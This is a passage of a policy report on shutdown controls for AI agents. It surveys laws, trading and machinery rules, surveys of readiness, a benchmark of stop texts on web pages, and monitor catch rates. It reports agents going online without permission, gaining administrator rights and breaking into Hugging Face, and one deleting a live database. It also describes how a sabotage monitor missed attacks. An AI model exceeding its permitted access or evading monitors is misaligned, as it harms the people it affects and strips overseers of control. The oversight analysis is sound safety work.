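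The definition is too broad in another respect. It sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control, and it includes a model acting against instructions in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill doesn't define. An agent that deletes a company's live database, as happened at PocketOS, might qualify. If every such case qualified, CISA could receive thousands of reports a year and overlook the few that mattered. The bill waives fines for minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but that wouldn't reduce the number of reports.

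### Other federal proposals

None of these federal proposals is law. Lieu has become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass shutdown powers between the November election and January, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

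In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That could matter a great deal in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

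Three more recent proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, as Transformer (December 2026) explains in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
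- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator's power to block a model does not require its developer to be able to stop it. Approval before release might keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves during internal tests. It also helps little when a fault appears months after release, unless the regulator can withdraw its approval and the developer has a working stop. The SAFE AI Act seems the most likely of the three to have made a difference in July, because an evaluator inside OpenAI might have connected the warnings from May and June. For the bank, the Kill Switch Act remains the most relevant federal proposal because it deals directly with models that customers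 already use.

### California's plan for a verified stop

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch. The order does not itself require a kill switch, but it gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to make recommendations on possible changes to the law, including how feasible and effective they would be. One possible change was a duty to build a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent organisation continually verify that it works.

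California published the resulting report on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards and could cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

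Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The developer would have the first chance to act, perhaps with a narrower measure than a state official would choose. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a refusal. If a developer said it needed six more hours to investigate, officials would have to judge whether it was stalling, while probably knowing less about the fault than the company did.

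California's panel wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down. This is its most useful difference from the federal Kill Switch Act, which would require CISA to check a shutdown after the company had carried it out. The department could investigate earlier, but the bill does not require regular tests. A demonstration could reveal in advance that a shutdown command reaches only some of the servers, or that another program restarts the model a minute later.

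Good verification needs independent verifiers, and California is still setting up a system for them. A new law creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and the September order requires the application procedure to be published by 1 May 2027. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The panel therefore suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose. It also recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise.

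The panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The shorter deadline makes sense only with a wider definition of an incident. If the June alert at OpenAI had qualified, the state would have heard about it by 29 June, provided someone at the company had recognised it.

All of this still needs legislation. California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". In the same week as the report, the state's attorney general used existing law to sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. A lawsuit can't stop a model in an emergency, but the risk of paying damages may lead developers to build better controls before a shutdown law exists.

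### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain has no general AI statute. Its data protection law gives people some protection against significant decisions made solely by a machine, including a right to human intervention. A mortgage applicant might therefore get a person to reconsider an automated refusal, but this right does not stop the system from being used on other applicants.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A binding British duty to maintain a stop control therefore seems unlikely soon.

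China has had binding rules for public chatbots and similar services since August 2023. Under Article 14 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must respond with measures such as a warning, restricted functions, or suspending or ending that user's access. These graduated measures include several that American legislators are now debating. But they apply only to illegal content and illegal use, so they are poorly suited to cases where an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.

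Chinese guidance is broader. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a government expert committee issued in 2021, call for people to have the right to halt an AI system at any time. Under the norms, suppliers should also prepare emergency mechanisms, monitor their systems and be ready to help others intervene lawfully. These are good principles for an administrative interface, but the norms contain no technical test or penalty, so a supplier could endorse them without building a working stop.

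Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which is in force, requires companies that provide high-impact AI to have a risk management plan, protect users, ensure that people manage and supervise the AI, and keep documents showing what they have done. Article 32 requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way of responding to safety incidents. Neither article specifies a stop button, a maximum response time or a separate interface.

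The Korean science ministry can investigate a suspected violation of the Act and order the company to stop or correct it. Because the order addresses a breach of the Act, it might not cover a system that complied with every rule and still caused harm. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is very little for a large developer. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

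## What can be learned from trading, machinery and driverless cars?

The laws on stock trading, factory machinery and driverless cars cover stopping an automated system in more detail than any AI law in force, and events have tested these controls. The closest case to the bank's agent is a 2012 trading failure, because it involved only software.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a 2013 order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the failure to an update of this router.

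In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and never retested Power Peg without it. The new code reused a flag, set in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, with nothing to stop it once the customer's order was complete.

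On 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered Power Peg. In about 45 minutes the router sent millions of orders to the market, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

### Why nobody stopped it

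Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell which system was at fault.

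Knight therefore seems to have noticed the problem quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse because Power Peg started running on those as well.

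The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. At the bank, that would mean closing the gateway before looking for the cause. It would also mean stopping the agent before restoring an earlier version, since the rollback could also go wrong.

One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic stop that acted when certain strategies lost too much money, but the router had nothing similar. In October 2011, leftover test data in another system had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders. A bank could easily repeat this mistake by putting a good stop on its lending agent and none on the agent that answers complaints.

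### The American rule: limits on every order

When Knight failed, a rule meant to prevent such failures, Rule 15c3-5 (the "market access rule"), had applied since July 2011. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

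*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, its price or size is out of range, or it looks like a duplicate. Only people the broker has approved may use the trading systems. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

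The rule works much like the bank's gateway, checking each order before it leaves, and does not mention a kill switch. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives its staff's views, explains that the checks must be automatic whenever an electronic system helps to execute an order. Someone handling an order by telephone and paper ticket may still check it by hand.

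The most useful requirement for AI is that the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer who trades through the broker, even a sister company, cannot raise its own limit. An exchange may supply the software for the checks, but the broker has to control it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that failed to do this and let a trading venue set their financial limits. At the bank, the agent is in the customer's position and must not be able to raise its own limit of 30 changes a minute. If the software company hosts the gateway, the bank should still set the limit.

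### The EU's "kill functionality"

European trading law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that knowledge, a firm could only cancel all its orders, much as Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone in June 2026.

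Cancelling orders would have helped Knight little because its orders became trades almost immediately. Two other provisions are better suited to its fault. Article 15 requires a throttle that switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Article 14 requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, a written policy on when to use the kill function, and a yearly test.

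Article 2 requires compliance staff to understand in general terms how the algorithms work. At all times, they must also have access to the kill function or be in contact with the people who do. This is probably because a trader whose algorithm is losing money may want to wait for the price to recover, while compliance staff have no trade of their own to protect. Exchanges have a similar duty, according to the FCA, the British regulator, whose handbook reproduces the rule.

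This is the closest existing legal model for a compliance interface with a stop, because one regulation covers the stop, the people who may use it and the records of who changed what. Most of it translates directly:

| Regulation 2017/589 | Equivalent for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff can use the kill function or reach someone who can (Art. 2) | Compliance staff have the number of the key holder on call |
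| Records of when a change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it (Art. 5) | The same four facts for every new prompt, version or permission |
| Each order traceable to an algorithm and a person or desk (Art. 12) | Each database change carries the agent's identity and the application number |
| Automatic shutdown after repeated executions (Art. 15) | The gateway suspends the agent after, say, ten identical changes, until an operator readmits it |
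| Alerts within five seconds (Art. 16) | At 30 changes a minute, two or three changes before the alert |
| Regular tests of emergency contacts outside trading hours (Art. 16) | A test call to the key holders at 3 a.m. |
| A restricted list of people with critical access (Art. 18) | A short list of key holders, with a log of what they do |

Under the bank's division of permissions, compliance staff have no stop button. That would satisfy Article 2 as long as an operator always answers their calls.

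These rules do not bind the bank's lending agent. But ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, notes that banks must follow them when they trade by algorithm. A bank with a trading desk may therefore already have a working example of the interface. ESMA also notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act. Loan scoring is a high-risk use, but the rule on stopping it that applies from December 2027 will be vaguer than the one for algorithmic trading.

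The briefing isn't binding, but it addresses two problems that the bank also has. ESMA expects a firm that buys its trading software from a supplier to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. It also distinguishes a "soft block", a warning that a trader can dismiss, from a "hard block", which no trader can override without a review involving the risk and compliance departments. Limits must apply to the total as well as to each piece of a divided order, because a runaway algorithm can stay under a limit by sending many small orders. The bank's agent could similarly evade a limit on changes to an applicant's income by lowering it 5% at a time.

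ESMA wrote the guidance after reviewing firms across the EU in 2024, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had the required checks, but their practices varied and were not always robust. After six years in force, the detailed regulation seems to have made these controls common but not uniformly good.

### Machinery: a remote control with very few buttons

From 20 January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's 2006 machinery directive. Its emergency stop requirements, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, closely resemble those in ISO 13850. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop the machine any sooner. Hand-held tools are also exempt.

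Several of the surrounding requirements suit software. If a machine has more than one control position, only one may run it at a time, but the stop controls at every position must keep working. The stop must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept going. For the bank, that includes the program that prints the agent's queued letters. The machine must not start unexpectedly when a network connection fails and comes back. Similarly, an agent should not resume work merely because its gateway is online again.

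The regulation also covers machines that learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The AI Act does not settle this point.

For autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless loader in a warehouse yard, the regulation describes something close to an administrative interface. A remote supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine and can only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. An intruder who took over the supervisor's console could still cause trouble, but could not give the loader a new task. A phone app that can only send "stop" is limited in the same way. The regulation also requires that the machine cannot operate when the supervisory function is off. Credentials that expire unless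 a monitoring program renews them would similarly keep the bank's agent from running unwatched.

The supervisor may give these commands only when able to see the machine and its surroundings, directly or by camera. This restriction should not carry over to AI systems. Read literally, it also rules out a remote stop when the camera fails, although the emergency stop must still work. Restarting a machine without seeing it is dangerous, but an operator who can no longer see what the bank's agent is doing has a good reason to stop it.

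In July 2026 the EU changed how these rules relate to the AI Act. Machinery had been on the list of products whose high-risk AI had to meet the Act's requirements directly. Cuatrecasas explains that the amendment moved it to a second list, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must instead write the substantive requirements, including those on human oversight, into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes a recital that gives the aim as simplifying the rules for AI-enabled machines. Manufacturers will have one main text to follow, but until the Commission acts, the stop on a warehouse robot comes under the machinery regulation, not Article 14.

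### Driverless cars: an order to leave

A driverless car is harder to stop safely than a loader in a fenced yard, because a car that halts in the road can block an ambulance. California therefore focused on moving cars out of the way when it updated its rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the update the most significant change since driverless testing became legal in the state in 2018.

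Local emergency officials can now send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing" message, which marks out an area. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave the area within two minutes of receiving the message. The two-minute limit seems to apply to the manufacturer's instruction to its cars, which may need longer to drive away. Under the DMV's adopted text, cars elsewhere must avoid the area, and the official decides how long the order lasts and can extend it.

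The rules also cover cars that are already in the way of emergency crews. Companies must give crews access to a manual override, so that a firefighter can move the car, and a two-way link that someone answers within 30 seconds. Companies must also update their plans for working with these crews every year.

Remote operations have their own standards. In remote assistance, an employee answers a query from the car or suggests a path while the car continues to drive itself, whereas in remote driving the employee steers. The rule text includes remote assistance among the systems that cybersecurity must protect, which makes sense because an intruder could use it to mislead many cars at once.

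A geofence has a useful counterpart in software. If the bank discovered that one employer's payslips were misleading its agent, it could block the agent from all applications that mention that employer and let it continue with the rest. The bank should enforce this ban in the gateway rather than in the prompt.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped at junctions and added to traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

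Nobody had ordered the cars to stop. Waymo explained three days later that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go on. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. (The 7,000 counts signals that cars got through, so it does not measure how many got stuck.)

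Waymo announced that it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It would also revise its emergency plans and its coordination with the city, and update its training for emergency crews. The first change addresses the cause, but it also means that a person checks fewer of the cars' decisions.

The bank has the same kind of queue wherever its agent refers doubtful cases to loan officers. Suppose the agent refers 40 cases an hour and the officers can settle 60. Then a large payroll company changes the layout of its payslips, and referrals rise to 300 an hour for three hours:

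backlog = (300 − 60) × 3 = 720 cases

time to clear it = 720 ÷ (60 − 40) = 36 hours

The referrals from three bad hours would take the officers four and a half working days to review, and some mortgage offers would expire in the meantime. Human review that works well on an ordinary day can fail when every case becomes doubtful for the same reason. The bank should set a maximum number of open referrals, beyond which the agent stops taking new cases and the operators get an alert. It should also decide what happens to a case until someone answers. The agent can usually leave the record unchanged safely, but a car in the middle of a junction has no similarly safe way to wait.

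A geofencing order might not have cleared the streets that night, because cars waiting for a remote employee to approve the next crossing would probably have needed the same approval to leave.

### What a service without a location can borrow

A worker beside a press can see a trapped hand and hit the red button, but nobody is similarly placed to notice harm from the bank's agent. The applicants it harms are at home, unaware that their recorded income has changed, and the loan officers see one file at a time. A physical switch is therefore of limited use. The agent's program may also run on a rented server in another country and its model in several data centres at once, so a switch on one rack might stop one copy of the model while another takes over the work. Cutting the power to a press removes the energy that makes it dangerous, but a program can start again on any computer that has a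 copy and a valid credential.

Trading suggests a way to control an agent without knowing where it runs. A trading algorithm's orders have no effect until they reach an exchange, and the broker can check them on the way. In the bank's case, the database and mail server correspond to the exchange, and the gateway corresponds to the broker's check. This works only as long as the agent has no route around the gateway.

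Exchanges also help carry out a stop, unlike most recipients of an agent's work. They accept cancellations, identify the sender of each order and keep their own records. An applicant's inbox does none of these things, and a mailing company might not either unless the bank's contract requires it.

Limits are easier to set in trading as well. A broker can express its exposure as a sum of money and block any order that would exceed the limit. The harm from a wrongly refused mortgage, or from a letter that frightens an elderly guarantor, has no comparable sum. The bank has to set limits on things it can count, such as changes per minute, sudden drops in income or complaints per hundred letters, and some harmful actions will stay within all of these limits.

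## Do operators of AI systems have working stop controls today?

Most widely used AI agents have a documented way to stop them, but few organisations seem to have checked how well theirs works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a documented pause or stop for 20 of 30 widely used agents. ISACA's *The AI security gap* reports that, in a 2026 survey of more than 3,400 people who audit, secure or govern computer systems, only 12% said their organisation has a written shutdown process that it tests regularly. Neither figure is based on a timed test of a stop control.

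### Stop controls in product documentation

The index covers general-purpose agents that anyone can start using with little setup, so the bank's lending agent, built for one job, would not have qualified. Seven of the researchers read manuals, websites, demos and policies, and filled in 45 fields for each agent, including one on stop controls, with information as of 31 December 2025.

Four agents had no documented stop control even though they can work unattended: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The paper's summary places the other six in neither group. HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n are among the index's 13 business platforms, the products most like the bank's agent. Some business platforms only let an operator stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A bank using such a platform could not pause its lending agent without also stopping the one that answers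 complaints.

A control can exist without being documented. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that a control was absent. They did not run experiments on the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

n8n, a program for automating office tasks, does have a stop. In the undated forum thread *Cancel Running Workflow Execution via n8n API*, a user points out that n8n's own screen can already cancel a running task and complains that its official programming interface cannot. A person could therefore press the button, but a monitoring program might have no supported way to do so.

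Operators may also be unable to reach a stop control that exists. *Stop execution from terminal*, by illusionandcards, describes an n8n task that used all the processor's capacity, so the screen with the stop button no longer loaded. Deactivating the task from the command line did not end the run in progress, and a reply confirmed that no command would. Restarting the whole program would have made other tasks fail. n8n may have fixed this since, but operators could not have learned of the problem from a manual that described the button.

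Many of the stops in the index are also part of the user interface. The entry for Claude Code, for example, records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. That does not help an administrator when the user is asleep or an attacker has taken over the user's account. The stop field does not cover how quickly an agent halts or whether the stop relies on the agent's own program. Twenty out of 30 is therefore probably an underestimate of how many popular agents have some kind of stop, and it does not show how many have an independent stop path.

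### What organisations know about their own stops

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, reported in March that 56% of respondents to its poll did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA's announcements paraphrase the poll question and do not account for the remaining 5%.

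Among 681 European respondents surveyed between 6 and 22 February, 59% did not know how long it would take to stop a faulty AI system, 21% said half an hour or less, and at most a fifth gave a longer estimate. These results do not support ISACA's suggestion that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, because not knowing the time doesn't mean it is long. A bank's privacy officer, for example, may have no idea how to stop an AI agent that an operator can stop in seconds. Of the respondents worldwide who gave any estimate, 82% (32 out of 39) said an hour or less.

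Those estimates are still only beliefs. Even within an hour, the bank's agent would alter 1,800 records at 30 changes a minute.

The question about a written process is a better guide to readiness, because an organisation either has such a document or does not. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 12% had a process that they tested regularly and 39% did not know whether they had one. The other 49% presumably range from organisations with an untested plan to those with none.

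The published results do not show how many organisations know who may halt a system. The closest question asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm:

- 28% named the board or executives.
- 20% did not know.
- 18% named the head of information or technology.
- 13% named the head of information security.

A board can be responsible for the harm without any of its members knowing where the stop button is.

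The poll counts individuals rather than organizations, so ten employees of one bank would count ten times. ISACA sells courses and qualifications in AI audit and security, which gives it an interest in finding a gap. With 3,400 respondents, the random error is less than two percentage points, but a large sample does not correct for bias in who chose to answer.

The evidence on banks is only suggestive. Duffus and May cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals by their employer, Wolters Kluwer, in which about 72% named either kill switch protocols or regulatory reporting of AI failures as the area where they felt least prepared. The figure combines two answers, so it doesn't show how many chose kill switches, and a bank's weakest area may still be adequate. Duffus and May also point out that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers will not switch off a failing system because critical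 work would stop with it. A survey question about speed would miss this problem. A better survey would ask when the organisation last did the AI system's work without it.

### An experiment with stop signals that the agent reads

Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested a way to stop an agent without having access to it. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures whether an agent doing something harmful on a website halts when it reads a particular text there. The benchmark first appeared in November 2025, and they later revised it with newer models.

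The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful instructions in eight scenarios, including harassment and the collection of personal data, on websites in a closed test environment. They put the text on the second page the agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused would see it. They tested four kinds of agent: one that reads text, one that also sees images, one with instructions to ignore any such text, and one running on a model without its safety training. They used five models, for a total of 13 combinations of agent and model.

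The researchers tried four kinds of text. They mainly measured the share of runs in which the agent halted as soon as it saw the text, excluding runs in which it had already refused on its own. To test whether the text also stopped well-behaved agents, they gave 250 harmless tasks to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs that halted at once (average of 13 combinations) | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2) |
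|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| A command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal notice citing computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised on a different model | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| A text that a program found by trial and error | 47.1% | 22.0% |

The best single result was for the image-reading agent on xAI's Grok-4.3, which halted in 98% of runs. On average, however, the most effective text halted the agent at once in fewer than half of the runs. Results varied widely between models. Averaged over all four texts, GPT-5.2 halted in 46% of runs and Google's Gemma 4 in 9%. Gemma 4 also most needed stopping, because it carried on to the end in 99.5% of runs when the page had none of these texts. When the agent had instructions to ignore such messages, the most effective text halted it in only 16% of runs.

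The damage to harmless work is just as serious. A plain command to stop cut the share of harmless tasks that agents completed from 79% to less than 1%, so it halted agents almost regardless of what they were doing. Lee and colleagues describe this as closer to a denial-of-service attack than a kill switch.

These numbers are rough. The researchers ran each combination once, tested only web agents and did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. A real agent might never open the page that contains the text, so the halt rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Newer models may react differently.

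Stopping an agent this way is weaker than closing a gateway because it works only if the agent reads the text and complies. The text also works the same way as prompt injection, so an agent the bank trained to ignore instructions hidden in applicants' payslips would probably ignore a stop signal too. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can send the signal, so an applicant could halt the bank's agent with a letter.

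Such a text makes more sense for a website owner who is dealing with a stranger's agent and has no account to revoke. The bank could put one on its online application form as an extra precaution, but blocking the stranger's connection would be more reliable.

KILLBENCH reveals little about the controls that operators normally use. Khan's tests of the pause and cancel functions in agent toolkits come closer.

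### Whether people notice and step in

A stop control only helps if someone recognises when to use it. OpenAI's staff first saw an agent going online without permission nearly eight weeks before the company began stopping its test runs in July 2026. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The incident shows that skilled people can see a warning and not act on it, but one case can't show how often that happens. Researchers can measure this in a controlled experiment by exposing many operators to planted faults and recording how many they catch and how long they take.

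Such experiments would have to cover several forms of human oversight. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they take effect, and 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. Another 11% said people intervene only after an alert, in which case oversight depends more on the quality of the alert than on how attentive staff are.

Anthropic has published figures on one such alarm, an automated monitor that looks for sabotage by its models. Axios reports that the company ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times each. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times out of ten, which gives a range for the average chance of catching an attack on a single attempt:

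lowest = (8 × 10 + 12 × 1) ÷ 400 = 23%

highest = (8 × 10 + 12 × 9) ÷ 400 = 47%

Axios reports that the monitor caught 50% of malicious behaviour, but this counts an attack as caught if the monitor flagged it at least once in ten attempts, and a real attack may happen only once. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so cruder misbehaviour may be easier to catch. A monitor that looks for sabotage might miss an honest mistake, such as entering monthly incomes as annual ones. The evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

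### What developers disclose

OpenAI changed its procedures after the July incident and published some of the details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting something of concern. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

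The most useful change is that uncertainty is now a reason to pause. In June, the staff on call let a test continue after an alert. But if both steps take the full time, an agent can still keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's long-term goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The monitoring also uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models, so a small deployer is unlikely to copy it in full.

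OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company had already used the incident to improve at least some of its monitoring, which may still miss a different attack.

The procedure applies mainly to training and testing, although monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model covers every use with tools. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but does not name the roles. In its two posts, the company neither explains how it would withdraw a faulty model from paying customers nor reports a timed drill in which staff did so. It plans to revise its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, to bring training and deployment together.

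Actual stops are better evidence of working controls than policies are. After the July incident, OpenAI paused the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and later stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June shows that a leading developer can cut off every customer of a deployed model, but not whether the company could stop a model that had gained administrator rights, as OpenAI's models had in July.

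Companies can also buy a stop control. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft unit that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce promises that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a bank should ask for a demonstration on its own systems before relying on that.

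### The missing measurement

This evidence suggests that stop controls are more common than proof that they work. Settling the question would require measuring, on AI systems in daily use, the time from the start of a fault to a verified halt and the number of actions the system took before it stopped. Manuals don't give that time, and ISACA's respondents could only guess at it. Laboratory tests don't account for operators who are away when a fault occurs.

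A bank could measure it during rehearsals by planting a harmless fault, such as a burst of changes to the records of made-up applicants, without telling the staff on duty.

A few successful drills would be weak evidence that the bank's stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in four has a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row (0.75¹⁰). To be 95% confident that the stop fails less than one time in 20, the bank would need 59 successful drills in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At four live drills a year, that would take almost 15 years.

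Twenty banks with similar systems could collect as many results in about nine months if they pooled them. The combined figure would not show differences between the banks, and some banks would be reluctant to report a failure. But a single failed drill is useful immediately because it gives the bank a specific fault to repair.

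## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and what harm can one do?

Any operator at the bank can stop its lending agent, but it is harder to decide who should be able to stop the model behind the agent. The same model may also sort patients' messages at a hospital and repair software at a power company, and a shutdown would take it away from all three organizations at once.

### Six candidates

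The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Who | What they know | How fast they can act | Why they might wait too long | Why they might act too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on duty | What the agent is doing now, but nothing about other customers | Seconds to minutes | Fear of blame for halting lending | Fear of missing a fault on their own shift |
| Deployer's management | What a stop would cost the business | Minutes to hours | Lost income, or no staff to take over | Bad publicity |
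| Provider of the model | How the model works, and complaints from many customers | Minutes to hours | Lost income and embarrassment | Fear of lawsuits |
| Cloud company | How much computing power a customer uses, but rarely what for | Minutes, once it decides | Lost rent from a large customer | It may sell a competing model |
| Regulator | Reports from several companies, but few technical details | Hours to days | Dependence on what companies tell it | Public fear or political hostility |
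| Court | What the two sides present | Hours to weeks | Procedure and unfamiliar technical questions | One-sided evidence at an urgent hearing |

The operator is the best choice to order a shutdown of the bank's own agent. But an operator at one bank can't tell whether the model is misbehaving elsewhere, so the provider, or someone who can overrule the provider, has to order any wider shutdown.

Incentives also depend on who pays for the harm. According to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), health care providers in most US states are liable when an AI tool they use harms a patient. Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and AI developers over who will control agents and answer for them. If the hospital pays and the developer controls the stop, the developer has less reason to use it. The American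 Medical Association wants to hold accountable whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm, which would reduce this mismatch.

### The case for government authority

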